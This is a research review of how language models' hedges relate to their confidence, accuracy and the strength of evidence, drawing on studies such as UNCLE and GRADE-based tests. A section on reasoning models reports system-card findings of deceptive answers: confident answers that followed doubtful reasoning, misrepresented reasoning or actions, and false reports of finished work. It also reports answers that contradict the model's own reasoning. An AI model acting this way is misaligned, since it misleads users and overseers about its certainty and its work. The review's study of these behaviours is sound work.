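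Within a set of questions, the values of a model's hedges tended to be similar. Liu and Cohan measure their spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the models. For hedges with a mean value of 0.80, that would be a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.23. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the two lowest figures, so a stronger model does not necessarily make finer distinctions. The spread may be small because these models were seldom unsure. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, but a few very uncertain sentences would be enough to produce that range.

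The values also shifted between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a hedge's value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for the same set of questions and between 0.12 and 0.29 for a different set. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while that of Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose only from 0.11 to 0.13. Part of the shift was related to question difficulty. For nine of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy on each set was above 0.5. "I think" therefore tended to go with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones, so a table of hedge values from one subject would be misleading in another.

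The order of the hedges looked more stable, but much of this stability came from the contrast between hedged sentences and sentences with no hedge. With the no-hedge category included, the average correlation between rankings from different sets was 0.68 or higher for 11 models. When Liu and Cohan removed that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models with published results, then, a reader could learn something from whether a sentence had a hedge, but much less from which hedge it was.

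The earlier *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) compared hedges with accuracy instead of confidence. It assigned each hedge a value, the percentage of answers using it that were correct. For instance, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions, and 20 were right, so the value was 65%. Across seven models, these values were fairly stable within a set of questions but not between sets, and the correlation between the hedges' rankings in different sets averaged only 0.21.

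Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used correctness in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They fitted a number to each hedge to predict which answers were right, then compared those numbers with how people read the hedges. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" was fitted at 0.355, while people read it as 0.853. The exact figure of 0.355 deserves little weight, because "can" and "reasonable to assume" were given the same number and "likely" was given zero, which suggests that the fit had few examples of each phrase. Neither study shows whether GPT-4o was confident when it wrote those words, because both measured correctness and a model can be confident but wrong.

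### Reasoning models hesitate more without being less sure

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Traces are full of phrases such as "wait" and "maybe", so one might expect them to reveal doubt better than a short answer does. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with seven models on problems in mathematics, science, law and multi-step deduction, and on expert questions from many fields. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and compared the decisiveness of each step with the model's confidence in it.

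Two pairs of models isolate the effect of reasoning training. Each pair consists of an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a model with the same architecture but additional training on reasoning traces. The table gives the ordinary model's figure first. An estimator called RCC estimates confidence by combining token probabilities with the model's internal activity and carrying over confidence from earlier steps.

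| Model and problems | Decisiveness | Confidence (RCC) | cMFG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level questions | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition mathematics | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, graduate-level questions | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

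After reasoning training, the models sounded much less certain, but their estimated confidence hardly changed. Their wording expressed less confidence than they were estimated to have, whereas the usual complaint about language models is that they sound surer than they are.

The ordinary Qwen model's score of 0.914 shows that a model can score high when both its wording and its estimated confidence are uniformly high. The drop after reasoning training therefore shows that the overall level of doubt in the wording no longer matched the estimated confidence. It does not show whether the new hesitation appeared at the steps where the model was least sure.

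Gani and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps. It was 0.445 with DeepConf, an estimator based only on token probabilities, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling consistency. Hesitant wording therefore tended to go with lower confidence, but two of the three correlations are weak. The figures are averages over models, tasks and prompts, and the calculation appears to combine steps from many traces, so they do not isolate variation within a single trace.

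DeepConf's higher figure may not mean that it is the better estimator. It measures how strongly the model favours certain next words, and Gani and colleagues suggest that it therefore closely tracks the surface of the text. Decisiveness is also a property of the surface, which may partly explain why the two agree. DeepConf also has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers divide its raw score by 8, a number they chose after looking at early results, and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would change most of the gaps between $D$ and $C$, and therefore the faithfulness scores, but leave the ranking of the steps almost unchanged.

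Which model appeared more faithful also depended on the estimator. DeepSeek-R1-8B had an average cMFG* of 0.784 with DeepConf and 0.771 with RCC, ahead of the larger QwQ-32B at 0.759 and 0.734. With sampling consistency, QwQ was ahead, at 0.674 to 0.660. The traces were the same in each comparison, so evaluators using different estimators could have reached opposite conclusions. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful made almost no difference to either model under any of the three estimators.

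### Can a model read hedges as people do?

Having people rate every claim would be slow and expensive, so all these faithfulness scores use a language model to judge decisiveness. These judges do well with familiar hedges in short sentences. Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 1,760 sentences that contained one of 16 phrases from a public survey of how people interpret probability words. The model's average score for "likely" was 0.71, compared with a median of 0.70 among people, and its average for "highly unlikely" was 0.06, compared with 0.05. The largest difference was for "probably not", at 0.33 compared with 0.25. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Llama 4 judge also gave stronger hedges higher scores.

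Model judges' ratings of how confident a text sounds match human ratings less closely when the text is longer. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and human ratings for short hedged answers, but only 0.63 for longer passages. In Liu and Cohan's comparison of eight judges on 800 texts of various lengths, the best reached 0.68. Reasoning steps and chatbot answers are more like these texts than like short hedged sentences, so low agreement between wording and confidence in a long answer may be partly due to the judge's rating errors.

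Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, object that the survey behind these checks covers only 18 phrases. They had four models write thousands of uncertain answers in freer language, and paid crowdworkers to rate from 0 to 100 how confident each one sounded. When GPT-5 scored confidence using a prompt in the style of Yona and colleagues, its mean squared error against the human ratings was 278, a typical error of about 17 points. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of 51, or about 7 points.

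However, the comparison favours the small model. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for the level of confidence a sentence was meant to express, and kept 12,762 out of 50,000. The small model was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter, so it could have learned which ratings the filter keeps as well as how people read hedges. The filtering also makes people seem to agree more than they do. Still, an error of 17 points is large enough to matter when judging whether one claim in an answer sounds less certain than the next.

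Judges may also be biased in particular directions. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number on 11 probability expressions and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. On average the models ranked the expressions as people do, but most of their numbers were higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average for this word is a poor guide, because some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The models' numbers for opposites also come closer to adding up to 100. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" total about 96, compared with 85 for people.

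A constant upward shift would do little harm when comparing claims within an answer, since it would affect them all equally. A bias that depends on the claim would be worse, and *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) documents one. Ten models and a group of people assigned numbers to hedged statements. The larger, newer models mostly agreed with people, but prior knowledge about a statement influenced models' readings of the hedge far more than it influenced people's.

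Suppose a model writes that caffeine "may" block adenosine receptors and that slow metabolisers on the pill "may" benefit from a longer wait. A judge's knowledge that the first claim is true might raise that claim's decisiveness score. The answering model probably also has higher confidence in the first claim. Decisiveness would then appear to follow confidence even though the hedges were identical. Evaluators could check for this by replacing the content of each claim with a neutral placeholder before the judge reads it.

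Decisiveness can also be hard to define when a sentence describes evidence. Gani and colleagues' instructions to their judge include sample sentences with target scores. One, with a target of 0.504, states that there was no convincing evidence that delaying certain foods would prevent allergies. The sentence is quite definite about the state of the evidence, but it casts doubt on whether the delay works. A single number from 0 to 1 can't represent both, although a reader deciding when to introduce those foods would need to know both.

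## Do models hedge the right claims in a long answer?

An average faithfulness score doesn't show which claims a model hedged. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by fixing in advance the facts a long answer must cover, determining which of them each model knows, and counting the hedges on known and unknown facts separately.

It is easier to compare how models hedge when they all have to cover the same facts. If researchers only ask for an introduction to *The Godfather*, one model may write about the plot and another about the awards, and each may hedge a detail that the other leaves out. A typical prompt in UNCLE is to write a paragraph on the film *V for Vendetta* that gives its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The facts and the correct answers (132 minutes, English, Owen Paterson and so on) come from Wikidata,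 a public database. Each fact also has its own short question, so researchers can compare how a model words the same fact alone and in a paragraph. UNCLE has 3,932 long questions about 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and more than 20,000 short ones.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

Yang and colleagues put each short question to the model five times, with some randomness in its word choice. They classed a fact as known to that model if at least one of the five answers was correct, and as unknown otherwise. They then requested the long answer with the instruction "You should express uncertainty for any aspect you are unsure about." GPT-4o labelled each fact in that answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, where "uncertain" covers both hedges and admissions that the model lacks the information. In a human check of 100 samples, 5% of its labels for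 long answers were wrong.

Combining the two classifications gives a confusion matrix. The paper's percentages for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B imply roughly these counts per 10,000 facts.

| | Stated correctly | Stated incorrectly or left out | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 5,027 | 1,072 | 61 | 6,160 |
| Unknown | 713 | 3,084 | 43 | 3,840 |

Ideally, every known fact would be in the first column and every unknown fact in the third. Yang and colleagues calculate five measures from the matrix.

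| Measure | Calculation | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to uncertain rate | Hedged unknown facts ÷ all unknown facts | 1.1% |
| Known to correct rate | Correctly stated known facts ÷ all known facts | 81.6% |
| Uncertain accuracy | Hedged unknown facts ÷ all hedged facts | 41.2% |
| Factual accuracy | Correctly stated facts ÷ all unhedged facts | 58.0% |
| Expression accuracy | Correctly stated known facts and hedged unknown facts ÷ all facts | 50.7% |

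Two of these figures look better than they are. Llama-3-8B did not know 38% of the facts, so about 38% of its hedges would have fallen on unknown facts if it had placed them at random. Its uncertain accuracy of 41.2% is only slightly higher. Expression accuracy mostly reflects what the model knows, since correct statements of known facts account for 50.3 of the 50.7 points.

The labels also have limits. A fact counts as known if the model gets it right at least once in five tries, and a model with a 20% chance on each try has a 67% chance of doing so. Many facts that the model usually gets wrong therefore count as known. Hedging on one of these facts would be sensible, but it counts as misplaced. A long answer that omits a fact is labeled "incorrect", so a model gains nothing by silently leaving out what it does not know. The label "uncertain" is all or nothing, so "probably" counts as much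 as "I have no idea". Liu and Cohan's average confidence for each hedge preserves that distinction.

A model may well be confident about a fact that UNCLE labels "unknown", for example when it gives the same wrong answer five times. If it then states that answer without hedging, its wording matches its confidence, but UNCLE counts the statement as a failure. The test therefore compares wording with the model's ability to give the correct answer, which is closer to truth than to intrinsic confidence. It hardly tests evidential support, because facts such as a film's length or a company's founding date are usually on record.

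### Ten models, few hedges

Yang and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. In each table cell, the first figure is for long answers and the second is for short ones.

| Model | Unknown facts hedged (%) | Share of hedges on unknown facts (%) | Known facts stated correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 32.3 / 2.6 | 87.9 / 97.4 |
| GPT-4 | 6.0 / 3.1 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 95.1 |
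| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 / 2.8 | 8.3 / 3.1 | 96.1 / 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.8 / 2.9 | 29.2 / 7.5 | 94.5 / 95.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 / 2.4 | 41.2 / 42.3 | 81.6 / 89.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.8 / 1.9 | 40.0 / 25.0 | 85.4 / 92.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 / 3.5 | 46.7 / 25.9 | 78.9 / 89.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.9 / 5.4 | 37.2 / 22.3 | 83.4 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.0 / 4.1 | 57.8 / 31.2 | 79.9 / 85.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2.8 / 4.8 | 44.3 / 22.8 | 84.7 / 92.2 |

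Even when explicitly instructed to express uncertainty, the ten models hedged few of their unknown facts in long answers. GPT-4 hedged the most, at 6%, and four models hedged about 1% or less. The larger versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 each hedged a smaller share of their unknown facts than the smaller versions did.

The few hedges were better placed in the six models that Yang and colleagues class as open than in the four they class as closed (the first four rows). One passage of the paper reverses this, but its table is clear. Some of the difference comes from how much each model knew. Qwen2-7B knew about half of the facts, so random hedging would have given it an uncertain accuracy of about 51%, not far below its 57.8%. It is fairer to compare how often each model hedged unknown facts with how often it hedged known ones. The published percentages imply that the six open models hedged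 between 0.8% and 4.0% of their unknown facts and between 0.4% and 3.0% of their known ones. Each hedged unknown facts more often, but the gap was never much more than one percentage point.

In short answers, eight of the ten models hedged more of the facts they didn't know than they did in long answers, although none hedged more than 5.4% of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hedged fewer. For every model except Llama-3-8B, a smaller share of hedges fell on unknown facts in short answers than in long ones. Most models therefore hedged more readily when a question concerned one fact, but mostly on facts they knew.

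Yang and colleagues also tracked individual facts across short and long answers. Mistral-7B hedged 14.5% of facts when it answered them one at a time, but it stated nearly all of these without a hedge in its long answers, and only 0.2% of facts were hedged in both. These figures conflict with the main results, which imply that Mistral-7B hedged at most about 8% of facts in short answers. Hedges do seem to disappear when facts appear in a long answer, but how often this happens is uncertain.

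### What training gained and what it cost

Showing a model examples of hedged answers helped much less in long answers than in short ones. When Yang and colleagues added ten examples to the prompt, Llama-3-8B hedged 12.5% of the facts it didn't know in long answers. In short answers, the same method raised the rate to 86.2%, but the model answered only 23.4% of the facts it knew correctly because it hedged almost everything.

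The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in two stages. The models first learned to imitate good answers, then went through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One version of each model trained only on short trivia questions. For each question, the preferred answer was an admission of ignorance unless the untrained model had answered correctly all ten times it was asked. A second version trained only on long answers prepared with LoGU, a method that keeps an answer's correct claims and rewrites the incorrect ones as expressions of uncertainty. A third trained on a mixture of short and long answers, 70% of them long. All three versions had the same amount of training data. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on long answers.

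| Training | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly | Unhedged facts that were correct | Expression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 81.6% | 58.0% | 50.7% |
| Short answers | 13.4% | 73.7% | 56.7% | 50.5% |
| Mixture | 34.2% | 65.7% | 58.5% | 53.6% |
| Long answers | 40.7% | 57.6% | 51.5% | 51.1% |

Training on long answers raised the hedging rate for unknown facts from 1.12% to 40.7%, but the share of known facts stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The matrix below shows approximate counts per 10,000 facts after this training.

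| | Stated correctly | Stated incorrectly or left out | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 3,548 | 1,553 | 1,059 |
| Unknown | 252 | 2,025 | 1,563 |

After training, the model hedged more selectively. It hedged 41% of its unknown facts and 17% of its known ones, up from about 1% of each. But expression accuracy barely changed, because the model gained about 1,520 hedges on unknown facts and lost about 1,480 correct statements of known facts.

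Hedging accounted for only part of the losses. After training, about 480 more known facts were incorrect or missing, and the share of unhedged facts that were correct fell by more than six percentage points. Omissions may explain part of this fall, because the published figures count them together with false statements. A reader who treated unhedged facts as reliable would still have been worse off with the trained model.

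Mistral-7B fared better than Llama-3-8B. Training on long answers raised its rate of hedging on unknown facts from 2.2% to 37.8%, but the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 78.9% to 62.2%. Its unhedged facts were about as accurate as before (53.3%, up from 52.7%), and its expression accuracy rose from 46.9% to 52.0%. Training on the mixture raised expression accuracy slightly more, to 53.7%. Teaching a model to hedge therefore doesn't necessarily make its unhedged statements less accurate, although Llama-3-8B's did become less accurate.

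Models trained to hedge in long answers also hedged in short ones, but training on short answers did not carry over to long ones. Llama-3-8B hedged 71.3% of its unknown facts in short answers after training only on long ones, but 13.4% in long answers after training only on short ones. A developer who trains a model to hedge on single questions therefore can't assume that it will hedge in a long answer.

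### Newer models

No UNCLE results appear to be public for models from 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) studies long outputs from more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it measures confidence, mainly from token probabilities, rather than hedging. Its tasks include multiplying matrices and translating scientific text. A program generates each task along with its only correct output, so nobody has to judge whether a piece of a model's output is right.

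Amit and colleagues distinguish two versions of AUROC. The first compares correct pieces with incorrect ones across all outputs, while the second compares only pieces of the same output. A model can do well on the first just by being more confident on easy tasks, like the difficulty-only estimator that Xia and colleagues simulated. Only the second tests whether a model's confidence separates correct from incorrect pieces within one answer, which is what a reader of that answer needs.

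They found that confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect answers for small pieces of the output, such as single matrix entries, although it worked better for whole rows. Reasoning before answering made the outputs more accurate but made confidence worse at ranking them. If the same is true of factual claims, a model that chose its hedges by token probability would put many of them on the wrong claims. But factual claims may well behave differently, because calculating a matrix entry is unlike recalling when a company was founded.

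The most recent evidence on hedging itself comes from short answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any response. Each question had a complete version and one that lacked a vital detail, such as a question about a chief's tribe that did not name the chief. The prompts did not mention uncertainty, so that the researchers could see how often the models hedged by default.

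The models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers, with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. A hedge was therefore informative when it appeared, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But hedges were rare, so for a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer, there is about a 70% chance that both are hedged or neither is. This keeps the AUROC down to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

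The incomplete questions show unmarked guesses most clearly because they leave out details needed to answer, such as which chief the user means. About a third of the responses were requests for clarification or refusals to answer. Of the remaining responses, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. But the models hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers included the assumed person or thing or noted that something was missing.

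Sadi and colleagues' coding probably overstates the share of errors without any hedge. They put plain statements in the same category as answers containing "likely" or "generally", so some of the 75.3% contained a weak hedge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers. The models were instructed to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

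The study compares how models word their claims with whether those claims are true. The researchers could not tell whether an error stated without hedging was a guess or a confident mistake, because the service that ran the models returned no token probabilities and they did not carry out a planned test of repeated answers. Because the answers were short, the results concern how often models hedge in general, not whether hedging varies between claims within an answer.

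### Do doubts in the reasoning reach the answer?

A reasoning model may write "maybe" many times in its trace and then give an answer with no hedges. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens claim by claim. Gani and colleagues compared wording with confidence at each step of a trace, but did not compare the trace's wording with the final answer's.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024), a safety report on the company's first reasoning models, has the closest thing to a count of confident answers that followed uncertain reasoning. OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning and answers in 102,443 o1-preview responses and flag possible deception. It flagged 811, of which 18 (0.02% of all responses) were of this kind. In one, the user wanted a word that fitted six clues. The reasoning settled on "Magic", but it also included a note that this might be wrong, the option of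 telling the user to verify it, and then two alternatives, "Battle" and "Hope". The answer stated that "Magic" fitted every clue and gave supposed reasons.

We can't calculate how often doubts disappear from the 0.02% figure, because OpenAI did not report how many responses had reasoning that contained a doubt. The monitor was also instructed to look for deception, and might not treat a dropped "maybe" as deceptive. In another 389 responses, the reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was incorrect, often because the model had made up a reference. Counting these as lost doubts too would make the total more than 20 times as high.

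Later figures are no easier to use, because they don't count overconfident answers separately. The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the monitor flagged 0.17% of responses, but its breakdown no longer has a category for overconfident answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in conversations representative of real use, about 4.8% of answers from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning model misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. These rates combine every kind of misrepresentation, including false reports of finished work.

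The doubts a model expresses in its reasoning would often be worth passing on to the reader. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) counted hedges in the reasoning traces of seven models answering multiple-choice questions, though they had only summaries of the traces for three of the models. The quarter of answers whose traces had no hedges were correct 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for all answers.

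However, a model need not repeat every doubt from its reasoning in its answer. If it expresses doubt about a sum, then checks it and finds it correct, it can state the result plainly. Pandey and colleagues allow for this by dividing the number of hedges in a reasoning trace by one more than the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify". A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2, and one with six hedges and no checks scores 6. This ratio alone separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75, well above the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found for hedges in answers. But the two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the gap can't be attributed to models leaving doubts out of their answers.

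Answers can depart from the reasoning in other respects. In one case from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a user challenged Qwen3-32B with "Are you sure?". The model worked through the question again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but it replied D. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), some models had a hint about the expected answer to a medical question. Their visible answers justified the hinted option with medical arguments that did not appear in their reasoning. Both papers concern which answer a model gives and on what grounds, and neither tracks hedges.

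Token probabilities in the final answer may not preserve the doubt either. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. As the models reasoned, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. The paper attributes the rise to the reasoning converging on a conclusion. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The spread of the answer's probabilities detected false statements about images with an AUROC of 0.899 in the version that answered directly, but only 0.492 in the version that reasoned first. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, did better, with an AUROC of 0.716.

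## Does a model's wording show how strong the evidence for a claim is?

No published study appears to have measured whether a model's wording changes when one answer moves from an established claim to a disputed or unstudied one. In the closest studies, researchers have asked models to grade the evidence for single claims, given them experimental results to weigh, or counted hedges in answers to contested questions. These studies suggest that models are poor at grading evidence, but few of them test how a model would word the same claims in an answer.

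### How medicine grades evidence

Many of the tests use medical claims, because guideline writers already grade the evidence for them. The best-known system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from trials starts at high, as in *Effects of Vibration Training on Bone Mineral Density and Balance*. Observational evidence starts at low, as in *Mitral Valve Prolapse and Anxiety Disorders*, but reviewers can raise it for reasons such as a large association or one that grows with the dose. *Can Resistance Training Prevent Breast Cancer-Related Lymphedema?* lists the five reasons for lowering a grade: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (such as evidence from a different kind of patient), imprecise estimates, and signs that some results went unpublished. The caffeine gene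 claim would start at high because it comes from placebo-controlled trials, but the conflicting results and the small number of slow metabolisers (32) would lower its grade.

GRADE also provides standard wording for its certainty grades. Reviewers who follow it, as in *Effectiveness of Physical Exercise Programs in Reducing Secondary Lymphedema*, write that a treatment "has an effect" if certainty is high, "probably" has one if certainty is moderate, and "may" have one if it is low. In such a review, "may" means that certainty in the evidence is low, not that the effect varies between patients.

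The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening and other preventive care, gives each service a letter grade that combines the size of the benefit with how certain the panel is about it. An A means high certainty of a substantial net benefit, and B and C mean a smaller or less certain one. A D means at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or does harm, and an I means the evidence is insufficient to judge.

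Later evidence can overturn a strong grade. In 2009 the task force gave an A to taking aspirin regularly for men aged 45 to 79 when the expected reduction in heart attacks outweighed the risk of bleeding. Three large trials published in 2018 found little or no net benefit in people without heart disease. In 2022 the task force gave a D to starting aspirin at 60 or older for this purpose.

### Models could not state the grades

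Tayebi Arasteh tested whether models can give grades like these. Of his 45,134 clinical claims, he could assign 20,611 a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. He tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, including six medical models and four trained for reasoning. He gave each model one claim at a time and asked it to rate the strength of the evidence with one of the four grades. Separately, he recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the claim and trained a linear classifier on 14,425 graded claims to predict the grade from that activity.

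The classifier had a median AUROC of 71.8 on a 100-point scale, where 50 is guessing. Because there were four grades, this score averages how well the classifier separated claims with each grade from all the others. The models' own grades were right 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight graded examples, compared with 25% for random choice. The 22.2% figure excludes six models that gave nearly every claim the same grade or did not follow the format. For the rest, the rank correlation between stated and assigned grades was −0.03, compared with 0.34 for the classifier.

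The classifier graded 47% of claims correctly, slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", the grade of nearly half the test claims. The classifier could learn from its training data how common each grade was, while the models had no way of knowing. It still did better than the models on AUROC and rank correlation, where this knowledge gives no advantage.

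The grades themselves are a larger problem. About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by an automated score for risk of bias and graded roughly the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". GRADE starts randomised trials at "high", so a model that applied it sensibly could easily be marked wrong. The models also received only a sentence about each trial's findings, which may not mention what risk of bias depends on, such as how researchers assigned and blinded patients.

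ChatGPT, a closed model, came closer to experts in a much smaller and older test. *ChatGPT fails challenging the recent ESCMID brain abscess guideline* reports that its evidence grades were similar to the guideline's on six of nine questions. Nine questions are too few to show much, and if most of the guideline's grades were the same, a model could match many of them by always giving that grade.

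### The signal was mostly vocabulary

If a classifier can recover the grade from a model's activity, the model might contain an estimate of evidential support that its wording doesn't show. Tayebi Arasteh ran several controls that make this unlikely. The table gives medians for classifiers that used the models' activity, except for the word-based program.

| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predict the grade from internal activity | 71.8 |
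| Same, after shuffling the grades | 44.8 |
| Predict the grade from word and letter patterns alone | 78.9 |
| Predict the grade within a single source of claims | 59.9 |
| Predict the grade on clinical topics left out of training | 58.0 |
| Predict the grade under a grading system left out of training | 52.0 |

A program that only counted words and letter sequences, with no medical knowledge, did better than the classifier. Adding the internal activity to the program's word-based score made the result worse by 5.6 points on average and did not improve it for any of the 22 models. The useful words may have been clues to the kind of trial. For example, researchers can blind a drug trial more easily than an exercise trial, so the name of a drug might predict a lower risk of bias. A classifier that used only hedge frequency, sentence length and word rarity scored 11.3 points lower than one that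 used internal activity, so hedges in the claims were not the main clue.

The transfer results fit this explanation. A classifier trained on two grading systems did close to chance on the third. On new clinical topics, its scores ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, and the highest scores came from topics whose claims all had the same source. The results by model size also fit. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored highest (75.7), while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 70.4. If the classifier relied on medical knowledge, we would expect the larger model to score higher.

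To check whether the grade signal was just a truth signal, Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade. On this set, the direction in the models' activity that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50.4. The same comparison had given 84.2 in the original collection, where well-supported claims are more often clearly true or false. The drop is evidence that the two signals differ, but the makeup of the balanced set weakens it. Almost all the low-grade claims came from one source and the high-grade claims from others, and the classifier could separate the grades almost perfectly (99.9). It may have been detecting the source, which had no connection with truth because of how he built the set.

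He also pushed six models' activity along the grade direction as they wrote, to see whether this would change how certain they sounded. It had no more effect than pushing in a random direction did.

The study measures evidential support, which few others do, but not wording. The models graded isolated claims on request and wrote no answers, so the results can't show whether they would have hedged the weaker claims. None of the 22 models was a closed frontier model. Tayebi Arasteh also notes that better prompts or a little training might elicit better grades from the models.

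### Newer models weighing evidence

Current models can judge evidence to some extent when a prompt contains it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol biological hypotheses, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. Each prompt included up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some hardly relevant. The models estimated the probability that each hypothesis was true, and the researchers compared these estimates with withheld results from direct experiments. Both models ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones fairly well (AUROC 0.752 for Opus 5 and 0.737 for GPT-5.6 Sol).

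Their probabilities were much less useful. Neither model did significantly better than answering 50% every time, as measured by the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Both tended to give probabilities that were too low, perhaps partly because exactly half of the hypotheses in the test were supported. A low starting estimate would be reasonable if most such hypotheses fail in ordinary research. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse.

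Igoe and colleagues also tracked how each new result changed the models' stated probabilities. The changes went in the right direction on average, but they were larger than the outcomes justified and depended on the order of the results. Compared with experts' ranking of the results by relevance, every model gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work in the same way. The researchers then trained an open model on thousands of these cases, and one version reached an AUROC of 0.820. When they trained it on two fields of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed fairly well calibrated but lost most of its ability to rank hypotheses. As with the clinical grades, much of what it had learned about telling strong cases from weak ones was specific to the subject.

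All of these scores compare a probability with the truth, even though the evidence is in the prompt. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) instead scored how well evidence supports a claim. They collected 16 small sets of papers on AI and wrote 96 conclusions that a reader might draw from them. Human reviewers labelled 61 "moderate", meaning that the papers directly supported them, and 35 "weak". A limited scope alone did not make a conclusion weak if its wording stayed within that scope.

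GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash labelled the same conclusions with F1 scores of 0.55 to 0.62, averaged over the two labels. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "moderate" would score 0.39. When Fu and colleagues also allowed "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.22, because the models often chose these labels, which the reviewers had never used. Part of this fall came from the scoring, which marked "uncertain" wrong even though it can be a sensible description of weak support. When the researchers counted both new labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score was 0.65, up from 0.56 with two labels, but the other two models didn't improve.

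So these models readily chose a label that expressed doubt when the prompt offered one, while the ten models in UNCLE rarely hedged in prose even when the prompt told them to. The tasks and most of the models differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to infer a model's wording from its labels. The sample is also small, and a second person checked only 12 of the strength labels.

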